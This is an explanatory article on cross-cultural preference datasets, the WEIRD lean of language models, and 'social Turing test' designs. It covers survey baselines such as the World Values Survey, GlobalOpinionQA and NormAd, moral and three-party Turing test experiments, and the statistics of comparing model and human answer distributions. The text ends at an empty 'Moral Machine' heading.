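# Cross-cultural preference datasets and the social Turing test for language models

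## Why human preferences from many countries are collected

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers. They record these judgments in a preference dataset, which shows which of several answers or outcomes people prefer. The judgments can depend on where people live, because people in different countries disagree about many of the things users ask models about, such as what a grown child owes a parent or when to defy a superior. Researchers therefore collect values, norms and preferences in many countries. They compare a model's answers with a regional baseline, meaning the measured answers of people in a country or region. Some frame this comparison as a social Turing test, which measures whether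 anyone could tell a model's answers on values and norms from those of people in a given region. Others use the same data to train the model.

### How comparisons train a model

After its initial training, a language model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers write some good answers for it to copy, but judging an answer takes less work than writing one, so they also collect people's judgments. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of the goals towards which developers align large models, describes several forms these judgments take. People pick the better of two book summaries or two answers to a question, rank several outputs from best to worst, or rate each output. These judgments cover only a small number of answers, so developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer, including those no person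 has seen.

Each answer gets a number, r, and developers usually assume that the gap between two numbers fixes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a person has a 50% chance of picking either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

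OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of its earlier model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company's hired labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Because OpenAI's labelers supplied both the training comparisons and most of the evaluations, the result most firmly establishes that the method moves a model towards the tastes of the people who judge its outputs.

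Direct methods don't use a reward model. In the best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers adjust the language model so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model.

Neither route accounts for where a judge lives unless someone builds that in. Suppose that 80% of the comparisons come from a country where three in four people prefer answer A, and 20% from a country where three in four prefer answer B. In the pooled data, A wins 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). The reward model gives A the higher score, and the trained language model leans towards A for every user, including those in the second country, most of whom would have chosen B. Recruiting equally from both countries produces a tie, which doesn't reflect the preference in either country. A wider pool of judges helps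 only if the dataset also records each judge's country and the developers use that information.

### Four things a dataset can record

"Preference" can mean many things in this field, and datasets with similar names can contain quite different data. Suppose a woman's widowed father can no longer live alone.

A woman who tells an interviewer that she finds it acceptable to move an ageing parent into a care home is expressing a personal value. Much of the cross-country data on values comes from the World Values Survey, which has surveyed people in more than a hundred countries. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) quotes one item, in which respondents say how far they agree that men have more right to a job than women when work is scarce. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) uses answers from 55 countries to 19 other items, on conduct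 such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes, and converts them to a scale from −1 ("never justifiable") to 1 ("always justifiable").

The interviewer next asks what most people in her town would think of a daughter who did this. She says they would disapprove. She has accurately reported a perceived social norm, a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave, even though she disagrees with it. Norms also apply to much smaller matters than euthanasia. The survey behind *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) covers 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies.

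The researcher then poses a dilemma with fixed facts, in which every option has a drawback. The only care home with a free bed is four hours away, and taking her father in would mean giving up her job. She says she would take him in. This need not contradict her first answer, because she never said a care home was best whatever the drawbacks. The best-known dilemma data come from the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world decided whom a driverless car should spare.

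Finally, she describes her situation to a chatbot and sees two replies. One recommends the care home. The other makes no recommendation but lists the likely costs and suggests that she ask her father what he wants. She picks the second because it is more useful to her. A dataset of preferences between model responses would record only that choice.

So one person has given four different answers without changing her mind. A researcher who trains a model on one kind of record and tests it on another may find a mismatch unrelated to culture.

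People's preferences between replies are especially easy to mistake for their values. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people from different cultural backgrounds chose between short morals for the same stories. When both morals were written by people, participants reliably favoured the one from their own culture. Yet in every condition they favoured a language model's moral over a human one, although the models' morals varied less across languages and relied heavily on widely shared values such as security and benevolence. A developer who trained a model on these choices between model and human morals would reward the more uniform morals and lose the regional differences that similar participants showed when both writers were human.

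### WEIRD samples and "Which Humans?"

Psychologists had already encountered the problem of unrepresentative samples. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and two colleagues named the populations from which psychology drew most of its participants WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They warned against drawing conclusions about human nature from a "particularly thin, and rather unusual, slice of humanity" (quoted in MacAndrew, 2026, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*). *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* gives IQ tests as an example of the practical effects. Western researchers did most of the development, checked the tests on Western samples, and so influenced decisions in education and organisations.

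In September 2023 a Harvard group that included Henrich extended this point to language models in *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023). They objected to reporting that a model performs at a "human" level without saying which humans. They pointed out that WEIRD people tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less respectful of authority than most of humanity. The group then treated a GPT model as one more country in the World Values Survey. They compared it with 94,278 people in 65 nations, whom interviewers had questioned between mid-2017 and early 2022, mostly face to face. The researchers put the survey's questions to the model and collected 1,000 answers to each. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables.

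A cluster analysis, which groups countries by the similarity of their answers, placed the model nearest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. However, the model was an outlier from every human population on two of the main dimensions along which the answers varied.

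To measure how closely the model's answers resembled each nation's, the researchers correlated the nation's average human answers with the model's answers across all the variables. They then correlated these scores with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the nations. The result was r = −0.70, the study's best-known figure, which means that people's answers resembled the model's less in countries more culturally distant from the United States. Distance accounts for about half of the variation between countries in resemblance (r² = 0.49).

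The paper's abstract attributes this correlation to cognitive tasks, but it comes from survey answers on values and attitudes. The measure of distance is also itself based on the World Values Survey. Its inventors computed it from the 2005 and 2010 waves, as *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* explains. A country whose people answer unlike Americans will therefore count as distant, and if the model answers like an American, the same country will count as unlike the model. The correlation thus shows little more than that the model's answers resemble American ones. Atari and colleagues found firmer support when they used figures from outside the survey. The model's answers were closer to those of countries with a higher score on the UN's Human Development Index (a correlation of 0.85), a higher logarithm of income per head (0.85) and a larger share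 of people online (0.69). Those correlations don't show whether the model's answers are more Western or simply more typical of rich countries.

The group also tested the model on cognitive tasks. In one, the respondent sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and says which two belong together. WEIRD people are more likely than others to pair words by category (hair and beard) rather than by use (hair and shampoo). The researchers ran 20 such triads 1,100 times, and the model's results were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In another task, they asked the model to complete "I am…" as an average person might. It mostly produced personal traits, as WEIRD respondents do, whereas people elsewhere more often name family ties and social roles.

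The paper identifies the model only as "GPT", which the group queried through OpenAI's API no later than September 2023. Researchers and journalists have since tested later models. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) tested five versions of GPT, up to GPT-4o, and *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Il Post reported that The Economist tested 25 models from several companies in June 2026.

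The cause of this lean is less certain than the lean itself. Atari and colleagues thought the training text was the most likely cause, since people in WEIRD societies write a disproportionate share of internet text, but they did not test this. Language alone does not seem to explain it, because MacAndrew reports that the results hardly changed when the team later repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish. Atari suspects that both the training text and the human feedback contribute.

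Preference training can evidently make a model's lean toward WEIRD countries worse, though it need not. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) measures how much of the spread in people's answers a model retains before and after this training. At 70 billion parameters, the values after DPO were 0.70 to 0.87 for WEIRD countries and only 0.11 to 0.60 for the others, a wider gap than before the training. In a family of models with 9 billion parameters, the gap was small at every stage.

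### Measuring a model and telling it what to do

Atari and colleagues used the World Values Survey as a baseline for measurement, but it can also supply training data. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 300 papers, describes projects that use surveys this way. In one project, CultureLLM, researchers had a language model reword World Values Survey data to create more training examples. A developer who trains and tests a model on the same survey will get an inflated score, which is one reason to keep the two uses separate.

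Survey data can establish what people in a country think, but it can't by itself justify having a model follow their opinion. Suppose that 70% of people in some country agree that men have more right to scarce jobs. If a user asks what people there think, the model should report a figure near 70%, and its answer can be checked against the survey. If an employer there asks whom to hire, the survey has no bearing on whether the model should recommend the man. Justifying that recommendation would require an argument about when a model should match local opinion. It is easy to move from the descriptive use of the figure to the prescriptive one without noticing.

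Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, cite a definition of cultural alignment as tailoring AI systems "to mirror the collective beliefs, values, and norms of specific user groups". Under this definition, a poor match with the baseline is always a fault. Orlowski and colleagues object that developers who work this way equate alignment with resemblance to a benchmark and never explain why the benchmark is meaningful. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on the evaluation of AI systems, wants evaluation to describe what a model is, as a distribution of answers, and not what it ought to be. She does not consider description neutral either, because whoever writes the questions has already decided which values will become visible.

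"Which Humans?" combines an empirical finding with a value judgment. It reports that the model's answers resembled those of Americans more than those of Ethiopians. Atari and colleagues call this difference a bias, which assumes a standard for how closely a model should resemble each population. Survey answers cannot provide that standard, however many are collected.

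## What a social Turing test asks

A social Turing test is one possible standard for how closely a model should resemble a population. A model meets it if nobody can tell its answers from the population's. The name comes from the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In that game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person.

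The use of "social Turing test" to mean comparing a model's values and norms with a region's has no settled source, and researchers have used the phrase for other things. Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012), in *Social Turing Tests*, studied how well people spot fake accounts on social networks. Others have applied the phrase to the online game described by Jannai, Meron and colleagues in *Human or Not?* (2023), in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a language model and guessed which it was. *A Turing Test for “Localness”*, a similarly titled paper by Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025), is about how to recognise a person's or a machine's ties to a place.

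Even with the definition fixed, a researcher could run the test in at least three ways. A test question might be whether it is acceptable to move an ageing parent into a care home.

- **Conversation.** A local judge chats with the model and with a local person, then decides which is which. The judge can ask follow-up questions or return to an earlier answer.
- **Single answer.** The judge sees one answer, such as "not acceptable", and guesses whether a local person or the model gave it.
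- **Distribution.** There is no judge. The researcher puts the question to many local people and many times to the model, then calculates how far apart the two answer distributions are. An answer distribution is the share of people, or of repeated model runs, that gives each possible answer.

The single-answer and distribution versions of the test are closely related, because the distance between the human and model distributions determines how well the best possible judge can do in the single-answer version.

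### From a distance to a judge's success rate

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the judge sees a person's answer or the model's. Let p be the share of people who give a particular answer, and q the share of model runs that give it. The judge's best strategy is to name whichever source gives that answer more often. This strategy succeeds with probability

½ × Σ max(p, q)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible answers. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. Since the shares for people add up to 1, and so do the shares for the model, the expression simplifies to

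accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2, where TV = ½ × Σ |p − q|

TV stands for total variation distance. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and even the best judge is then right only half the time. It is 1 when people and the model never give the same answer, and the best judge is then always right.

Suppose that 50% of people in a country find the care home acceptable, 30% say it depends and 20% find it unacceptable. Across repeated runs, a model gives these answers 90%, 10% and 0% of the time. The gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so TV is 0.4 and the best judge is right 70% of the time. The judge guesses "model" after hearing "acceptable" and "person" after anything else. Seeing a person's answer and the model's side by side raises the success rate only to 71%.

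Jannai and colleagues quote Turing's prediction that within about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The model in this example would just meet that threshold, even though it never gives the answer that a fifth of the population gives.

Now suppose that a second model always answers "acceptable", the group's most common answer. TV rises to 0.5, and the best judge is right 75% of the time. This model is easier to detect than the first, even though none of its answers looks odd on its own. A developer who scored models by how often they gave a country's most common answer would give it a perfect score.

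Researchers can score similarity in other ways, but TV translates directly into a judge's best possible chance of spotting the model. Real judges don't know the exact percentages and will usually do worse, so a panel's failure to spot the model doesn't establish that the distributions match. If the judge reads free text, the relevant distributions include wording, length and spelling, so a model whose opinions match a country's perfectly can still be identified by its style.

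One answer is also very little evidence, so a judge who sees only one can easily miss a gap that is plain to a researcher with the whole dataset. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and the model answers yes 60% of the time, TV is 0.1 and the best judge of a single answer is right only 55% of the time. If the same judge sees 100 answers, either from 100 people or from 100 model runs, counting the yeses raises the success rate to about 84%.

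### Matching every question separately is not enough

People's answers to different questions are often correlated, and comparing one question at a time doesn't measure this. Suppose a survey asks whether a grown child must take in a parent who can't live alone, and whether using a care home brings shame on a family. Half the country answers yes to both, and the other half no to both. A model answers each question independently, with a 50% chance of yes.

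On either question alone, TV is 0. But a judge who sees both answers can guess "person" when they agree and "model" when they differ. This judge correctly identifies every person and half of the model's pairs, for an accuracy of 75%. With five questions linked in this way, accuracy reaches 97%.

In the example, half of the model's answer pairs combine views that nobody in the country holds together, and a table of separate percentages would not reveal this. Real opinions are less closely linked, but the same problem arises. Comparing whole sets of answers quickly becomes impractical, because twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations, over ten times the number of people in the survey data that Atari and colleagues used. Researchers can instead check pairs or small groups of questions. In a conversation, a judge can look for the same faults by asking how one answer fits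 with another.

### Judges in conversation

In the experiments closest to a social Turing test, judges try to tell a human from a machine, and values come up only if a judge raises them. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, followed Turing's original arrangement. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and analysed 1,023 games.

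The researchers gave some models only background on the game and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could detect a weak imitation. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

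| Machine | Student judges | Prolific judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, short instruction | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short instruction | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 17% | 25% |

In a longer, 15-minute version with new Prolific participants, judges still picked GPT-5 with the persona over the real human in 59% of games, and LLaMa in 56%.

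The students were better than the Prolific judges at telling each machine from a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that they could use knowledge they shared with fellow students, such as the latest slang or where to eat on campus. A social Turing test with local judges relies on the same advantage. However, the students were about 18 years younger on average, so shared local knowledge may not explain the difference. Even with that knowledge, they usually picked GPT-4.5 over another student as the human.

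Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games. Whether this counts as a pass is disputed. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never outperform humans on such a test and that its best possible score is 50%. A judge who learned to pick the less convincing candidate would have been right 73% of the time, so the conversations evidently differed. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also vary in how human they seem, so one person might regularly beat another, and a machine can do the same. This reply is fair if the test is about seeming human, but it fails for a social Turing test, where the standard is how people in the region actually answer. A model that judges find more typical than the locals misses that standard, as does the model that always gives the most common answer.

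An experiment in Finland came closer to using local judges in the relevant sense. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finns to identify the model, partly because Finnish is scarce in training text and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In May 2026, 36 participants typed questions in Finnish and saw two answers side by side, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. Each asked at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

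Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They cited it in 23 rounds, and were right in only two and wrong in 15. They did better when they relied on memories, tastes and feelings, or on what they knew of language models' weaknesses.

With only 36 verdicts, the result is compatible with a true success rate as high as about two in three, counting undecided verdicts as half right. The researchers also told the model roughly how long the human's answer was, which removed length as a possible clue, and they did not include a weak machine like ELIZA as a check on the judges. Since participants could ask whatever they liked, a model could pass by sounding Finnish without expressing each opinion about as often as Finns do.

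Segersven and Henttonen build on two decades of sociological research in which an outsider tries to pass as a member of a group. Success in these tests depends on the outsider's fluency and on whether the judges know what to ask. In earlier work, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found majority Finns hard to imitate. In another test, a language model got rock climbers' slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A model might therefore pass with one panel of judges and fail with another from the same country that asks better questions.

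### Judges of moral answers

Moral Turing tests resemble the single-answer version more closely. Allen and colleagues proposed the idea in 2000, as Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Judges try to tell a machine's moral reasoning from a person's. A machine could fail by reasoning noticeably better than people, so Allen's group also proposed a comparative test in which judges pick the more moral answer instead of identifying its source.

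Aharoni and colleagues ran modified forms of both with 286 American adults. Participants read ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other came from the highest-rated answers written by 68 undergraduates. Before they knew that a machine was involved, participants judged GPT-4's passages more intelligent, fair and trustworthy, and agreed with them more often. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Four in five participants (80.1%) were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 did not pass as human.

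Style may account for much of this. The researchers had not asked GPT-4 to imitate a person, and its passages were longer on average (405 characters against 324). Seventy percent of participants named length as a difference, and the same share named word choice.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, tried to remove such clues. Thirty people and 30 runs of a GPT-3.5 model answered 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a justification. Some scenarios were trivial, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Another 230 participants saw single responses and guessed whether a person or a machine had written them. They were right 64% of the time with an older version of the model and 71% with a newer one. When the researchers shortened the older version's answers and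 added typing errors, the success rate fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

Some of the clues that remained after the rewriting were in the opinions. The models were more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several, and words such as "save" and "sacrificing" still pointed to a machine. A social Turing test should pick up such differences, whereas typing errors and length are distractions. To test values alone, a researcher could show judges only the yes-or-no answers or have one editor rewrite every justification.

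As in Aharoni's experiment, people could often identify the machine and still prefer what it wrote. In the dilemmas that required direct personal action, Garcia's participants agreed more with the model's responses than with the human ones. They also agreed less with any response they believed came from a machine, whoever had written it. The GPT-3.5 models are now several generations old, so the detection rates are mostly of historical interest. The difference between preferring an answer and mistaking it for a person's matters more, because developers train models on preferences. Rewarding a model for the answers people prefer can make it less like those people, as the story morals in *Lessons Without Borders?* also suggested.

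### A random human from more than 50 countries

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, statistically compared chatbots with people on a personality questionnaire and on standard games from behavioural economics, which measure traits such as trust, fairness and willingness to take risks. The comparison group was 108,314 people from more than 50 countries, according to Scimex's *Is ChatGPT a better person than you?*, which reproduces the journal's media release. GPT-4's behaviour and personality traits were "statistically indistinguishable from a random human".

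Comparing a model with a random human is a lenient test, because people vary so much that any reasonably common choice could plausibly be somebody's. A model that makes the same choice every time would still look normal if each choice were judged separately. Mei and colleagues report that the chatbots' behaviour often differed from both the average and the modal human behaviour, usually by being more altruistic and cooperative. Jared Wadley's University of Michigan interview about the study describes ChatGPT's personalities and preferences as "much narrower than the human distribution". That narrowness would lower the model's score on a test that compared whole distributions.

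Pooling countries creates another problem, because a model can match the pooled data without matching people in any one country. Suppose that in one country 90% of people split a sum of money evenly with a stranger, and in another country with equal representation in the data, only 10% do. Half the pooled population splits evenly, so a model that does so half the time matches the pool exactly. Yet the best judge could tell its choices from those of people in either country 70% of the time. A social Turing test therefore needs a separate baseline for each region, however large the international sample is.

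### What passing would establish

Passing the conversation version would mean that the model could stand in for a local person without these judges noticing, on the subjects they raised. The result would apply only to the model with the instructions it was given. In Jones and Bergen's study, removing the persona cut GPT-4.5's win rate from 73% to 36%. Similarly, a model that passes when told to answer as a person from Kenya may be easy to detect when a Kenyan user asks it a question without that instruction.

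The distribution version could support a stronger claim. If a model matched a region's answers, and the correlations between them, on a wide range of questions it had not been trained on, a researcher might cautiously use it to predict how people there would answer similar questions. The model could still be wrong about particular groups, for example by giving the right national percentages while attributing young people's views to older people. Opinions also change, so the model would need testing against new surveys.

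Passing any version of the test would not show that the model acts on the answers it gives. A model asked to respond as a local might call a care home unacceptable as often as local people do, then recommend one to every user who asks for advice. Passing also would not show that the local answers are right, or that imitating them is a good aim.

Some researchers have proposed alternatives to testing whether AI can imitate a human. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star proposed judging a system by whether a community can accept and use it. She called this the "Durkheim test", after Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology. More recently, an article in *Science* argued against judging AI by whether it can imitate or replace a human. It proposed asking whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether working with it empowers people, and whether its use benefits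 society as a whole. CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, summarises the article in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

A system could do well on these tests and badly on a social Turing test, or the reverse. Suppose a town's social workers adopt a model that helps families compare ways of caring for an elderly relative. Everyone can tell it is a machine, and its answers about family duty differ from the townspeople's, but families find that it lays out their options clearly, and the social workers can correct it when it gets local services wrong. Another model might answer every question about duty as the townspeople do, and they might still refuse to discuss their parents with it.

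## Surveys and experiments as regional baselines

A social Turing test needs a record of how people in the region answer, and often one already exists. These records differ in whom the researchers asked, how they found those people and what they asked about. A random sample of Nigerian adults can support a claim such as "the model accepts divorce about as often as Nigerians do". A sample of people who visited a website supports claims only about those visitors, and a guide to a country's manners doesn't support claims about percentages.

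### Surveys of whole populations

The World Values Survey is the usual starting point. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and had 94,728 participants from 64 countries or territories, according to *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024). Atari and colleagues gave slightly different totals for the same period; the survey's archive has released several versions of the data. All participants get the same 290 questions, of which 259 cover matters such as trust, happiness, economic values and social norms, and 31 cover the participants themselves. Some countries add their own questions.

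A national team runs the World Values Survey in each country. According to a brochure from the survey, the team must use a translation of the core questionnaire, and the survey's executive committee must accept its sampling plan before interviews begin. The sample should represent everyone aged 18 or over living in a private household, whatever their nationality or language. For the fifth wave, the International Household Survey Network's catalogue lists a minimum of 1,200 completed interviews in most countries.

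National teams adapt the World Values Survey's rules. In South Korea, Gallup Korea aimed for 1,200 adults and left out Jeju Island, which has less than 1% of the population, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*. The association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland* describes how the New Zealand team posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll instead of interviewing them face to face. The roll lists citizens and permanent residents, so the team could not have sampled anyone on a temporary visa, although the survey's rules cover all residents. Such gaps barely change national percentages, but they matter a great deal for claims about recent migrants.

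Europe has a parallel survey, the European Values Study. In 2008 its teams approached a random sample of adults in every participating country, according to its *Methods and sample*. The two programmes share many questions, some repeated since the early 1980s. Since 2017 the European study has covered Europe and the World Values Survey the rest, according to the World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2020). The combined data from all waves, known as the Integrated Values Surveys, include more than 638,000 respondents in 117 countries or territories, according to a blog post, *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020*. That is the widest coverage available, but some of the answers date from 1981. A researcher who wants to know whether a model resembles a country today should use only that country's latest wave. The older waves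 can help show whether a model's answers resemble those of an earlier generation.

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) covers fewer subjects in more depth. Its members run a survey on one topic each year. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 481,629 respondents on ten topics and keeps between 46 and 60 multiple-choice questions on each. The family and gender roles topic, for example, has 54 questions and covers 39 countries. This depth suits claims about one area of life, including how people's answers to different questions about it relate to each other. But the family data date from 2012 and the health data from 2021, so a score averaged over all ten topics compares the model with populations surveyed up to nine years apart.

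### The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions

The survey has hundreds of questions. To summarize the results, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used a selection of the questions to place each country on a map with two axes.

The vertical axis of the World Values Survey's cultural map runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Countries near the traditional end give religion a large role and tend to respect authority. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* describes this as a range from concern with sheer survival to concern with quality of life, trust and self-realisation. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) instead describes it as how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. The German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft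 places Egypt, Morocco and Qatar towards the traditional and survival ends, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends.

The map's makers report that the same two dimensions have reappeared in successive survey waves, with countries keeping similar relative positions. They also report that populations tend to move towards secular and self-expression values as they grow richer and better educated, which they call "emancipatory moral progression". The term implies approval of this change, but researchers can use the coordinates without sharing that approval.

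If a model answers the selected questions, a researcher can put it on the map and measure its distance from each country. The distances show which way the model leans, but little else. A country's point is an average, so it hides disagreement. Suppose half of a country's people score −1 on an axis and half score +1, while a model always scores 0. The model and the country then have the same position on that axis, even though nobody in the country scores 0. The map also leaves out most of the questionnaire, so two neighbours on it can disagree about immigration or the environment. A short distance on the map is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass a social Turing test.

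### How large a gap has to be

Even a perfect random sample gives only an estimate. If a share p of the population would answer yes, and a researcher asks n people chosen at random, the typical error in the result is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 100 respondents split evenly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. About 95% of such samples land within two standard errors of the true figure, which could therefore easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If a model answers yes 54% of the time, the survey gives no reason to think it differs from the country. With 1,200 respondents, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and a four-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

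Real surveys are somewhat less precise than the formula suggests, because interviewers usually visit several households in the same area, and neighbours tend to think alike. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. With a design effect of 2, those 1,200 interviews give only as much precision as a simple random sample of 600, and the standard error is 2 points.

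Sampling error also makes models look worse than they are. Suppose a model matches an evenly divided country exactly. The sample percentage will usually miss 50% by a little, so the model will appear to be off by an average of 4 points when the sample has 100 people, and by just over 1 point when it has 1,200. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this error, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. A researcher who ranks countries by their distance from a model will therefore tend to place those with small samples too far away. The same problem affects groups within a country, since a national sample of 1,200 may include only 100 young people from rural areas. If that group is evenly divided on a question, its estimated percentage has a standard error of 5 points.

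### Turning a survey into a test

A survey interview must be rewritten before a model can take it, and the rewriting affects what a score means. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA at the AI company Anthropic. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each question and country, they recorded the share of respondents who chose each option, which lets them score how similar a model's distribution of answers is to that country's. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The share choosing the economy was 41% in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

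Durmus and colleagues chose these surveys because social scientists had designed them carefully, people in many countries had answered them, and multiple-choice answers are easy to score. They also warn that the questions were not designed for language models, so a model's answers may not measure the same thing as a person's. They acknowledge that using a single distribution per country hides differences among its regions, generations or classes.

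Pew supplied 86% of the collection's questions, and its surveys cover subjects such as politics, media and technology, so an overall score depends more on opinions about public affairs than on opinions about divorce or filial duty. The researchers compare a model with a country only on questions that people there answered, so the scores for two countries can be based on different questions. A fair ranking would use only questions answered in both countries.

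Zhao and colleagues built WorldValuesBench from individual participants' answers. Each example contains facts about one person, such as country, education and whether they live in a town, along with a question and that person's answer. The dataset has more than 21 million examples, drawn from 239 of the survey's questions that make sense in any region and have ordered answers (from "very important" to "not at all important", for example). This format suits claims about groups within countries, which GlobalOpinionQA's national percentages cannot support.

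The researchers treated "don't know" as missing data, so the baseline describes only people who gave an opinion. They also divided participants, not questions, into training and test sets. The same 239 questions appear in both, so a model trained on one set will get an inflated score on the other.

For their own trial, Zhao and colleagues used a subset of 36 questions. They grouped people by continent, education, and urban or rural home, and took five answers per group to each question. When five people split almost evenly, the standard error is about 22 percentage points. The researchers mostly combined groups, which reduces the error. But they weighted every group equally, so educated city dwellers in Oceania count as much as those in Asia, and the combined figures don't represent any actual population.

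SocioBench, which Wang and colleagues built from the ISSP, has the same problem in its standard version. It uses 500 respondents per topic, spread over 25 to 39 countries, or an average of 13 to 20 people per country. The model plays one respondent at a time, and the researchers count how often it picks that person's exact answer. With all countries combined, they can test whether a model predicts individuals better than guessing. A baseline for a single country is better drawn from the full ISSP data.

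### Etiquette without a survey

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model knows rules of etiquette, which none of these surveys would reveal. It contains 2,633 short situations from 75 countries. In one set in Egypt, Michael eagerly finishes his meal at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed it. The model has to say whether this was acceptable. The expected answer is no, because a guest in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate.

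The rules come from the Cultural Atlas, which several Australian organisations set up to teach the Australian public about other cultures. Its makers interviewed members of each community and had community experts, religious leaders and academics check the entries. GPT-4 turned the entries into stories that follow a local rule, break one, or are neutral because they are based on a rule from elsewhere that has no bearing on the country. The researchers also used GPT-4 to filter out stories that didn't fit their labels.

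Workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of 300 stories and on average approved 84% of what they were asked to verify. They checked whether each story, label and rule agreed with one another and with the Atlas. Nobody asked a sample of Egyptians whether an empty plate is rude, or whether they still care. A high score on NormAd supports the claim that a model can apply a documented rule to a new situation. It cannot show that the model's answers match a population's, because the dataset contains no distribution of answers to compare them with. If 60% of Egyptians follow the rule about plates and 40% find it old-fashioned, the expected answer is still no. The survey of everyday norms in 90 societies mentioned earlier is a better baseline for comparing a model's answers with a population's.

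Each country's score is also rough, because it is based on only about 35 stories. If a model is right half the time, the standard error is more than 8 points. The standard error formula for respondents also applies to test questions, provided that the stories are a fair sample of the country's etiquette.

### The Moral Machine

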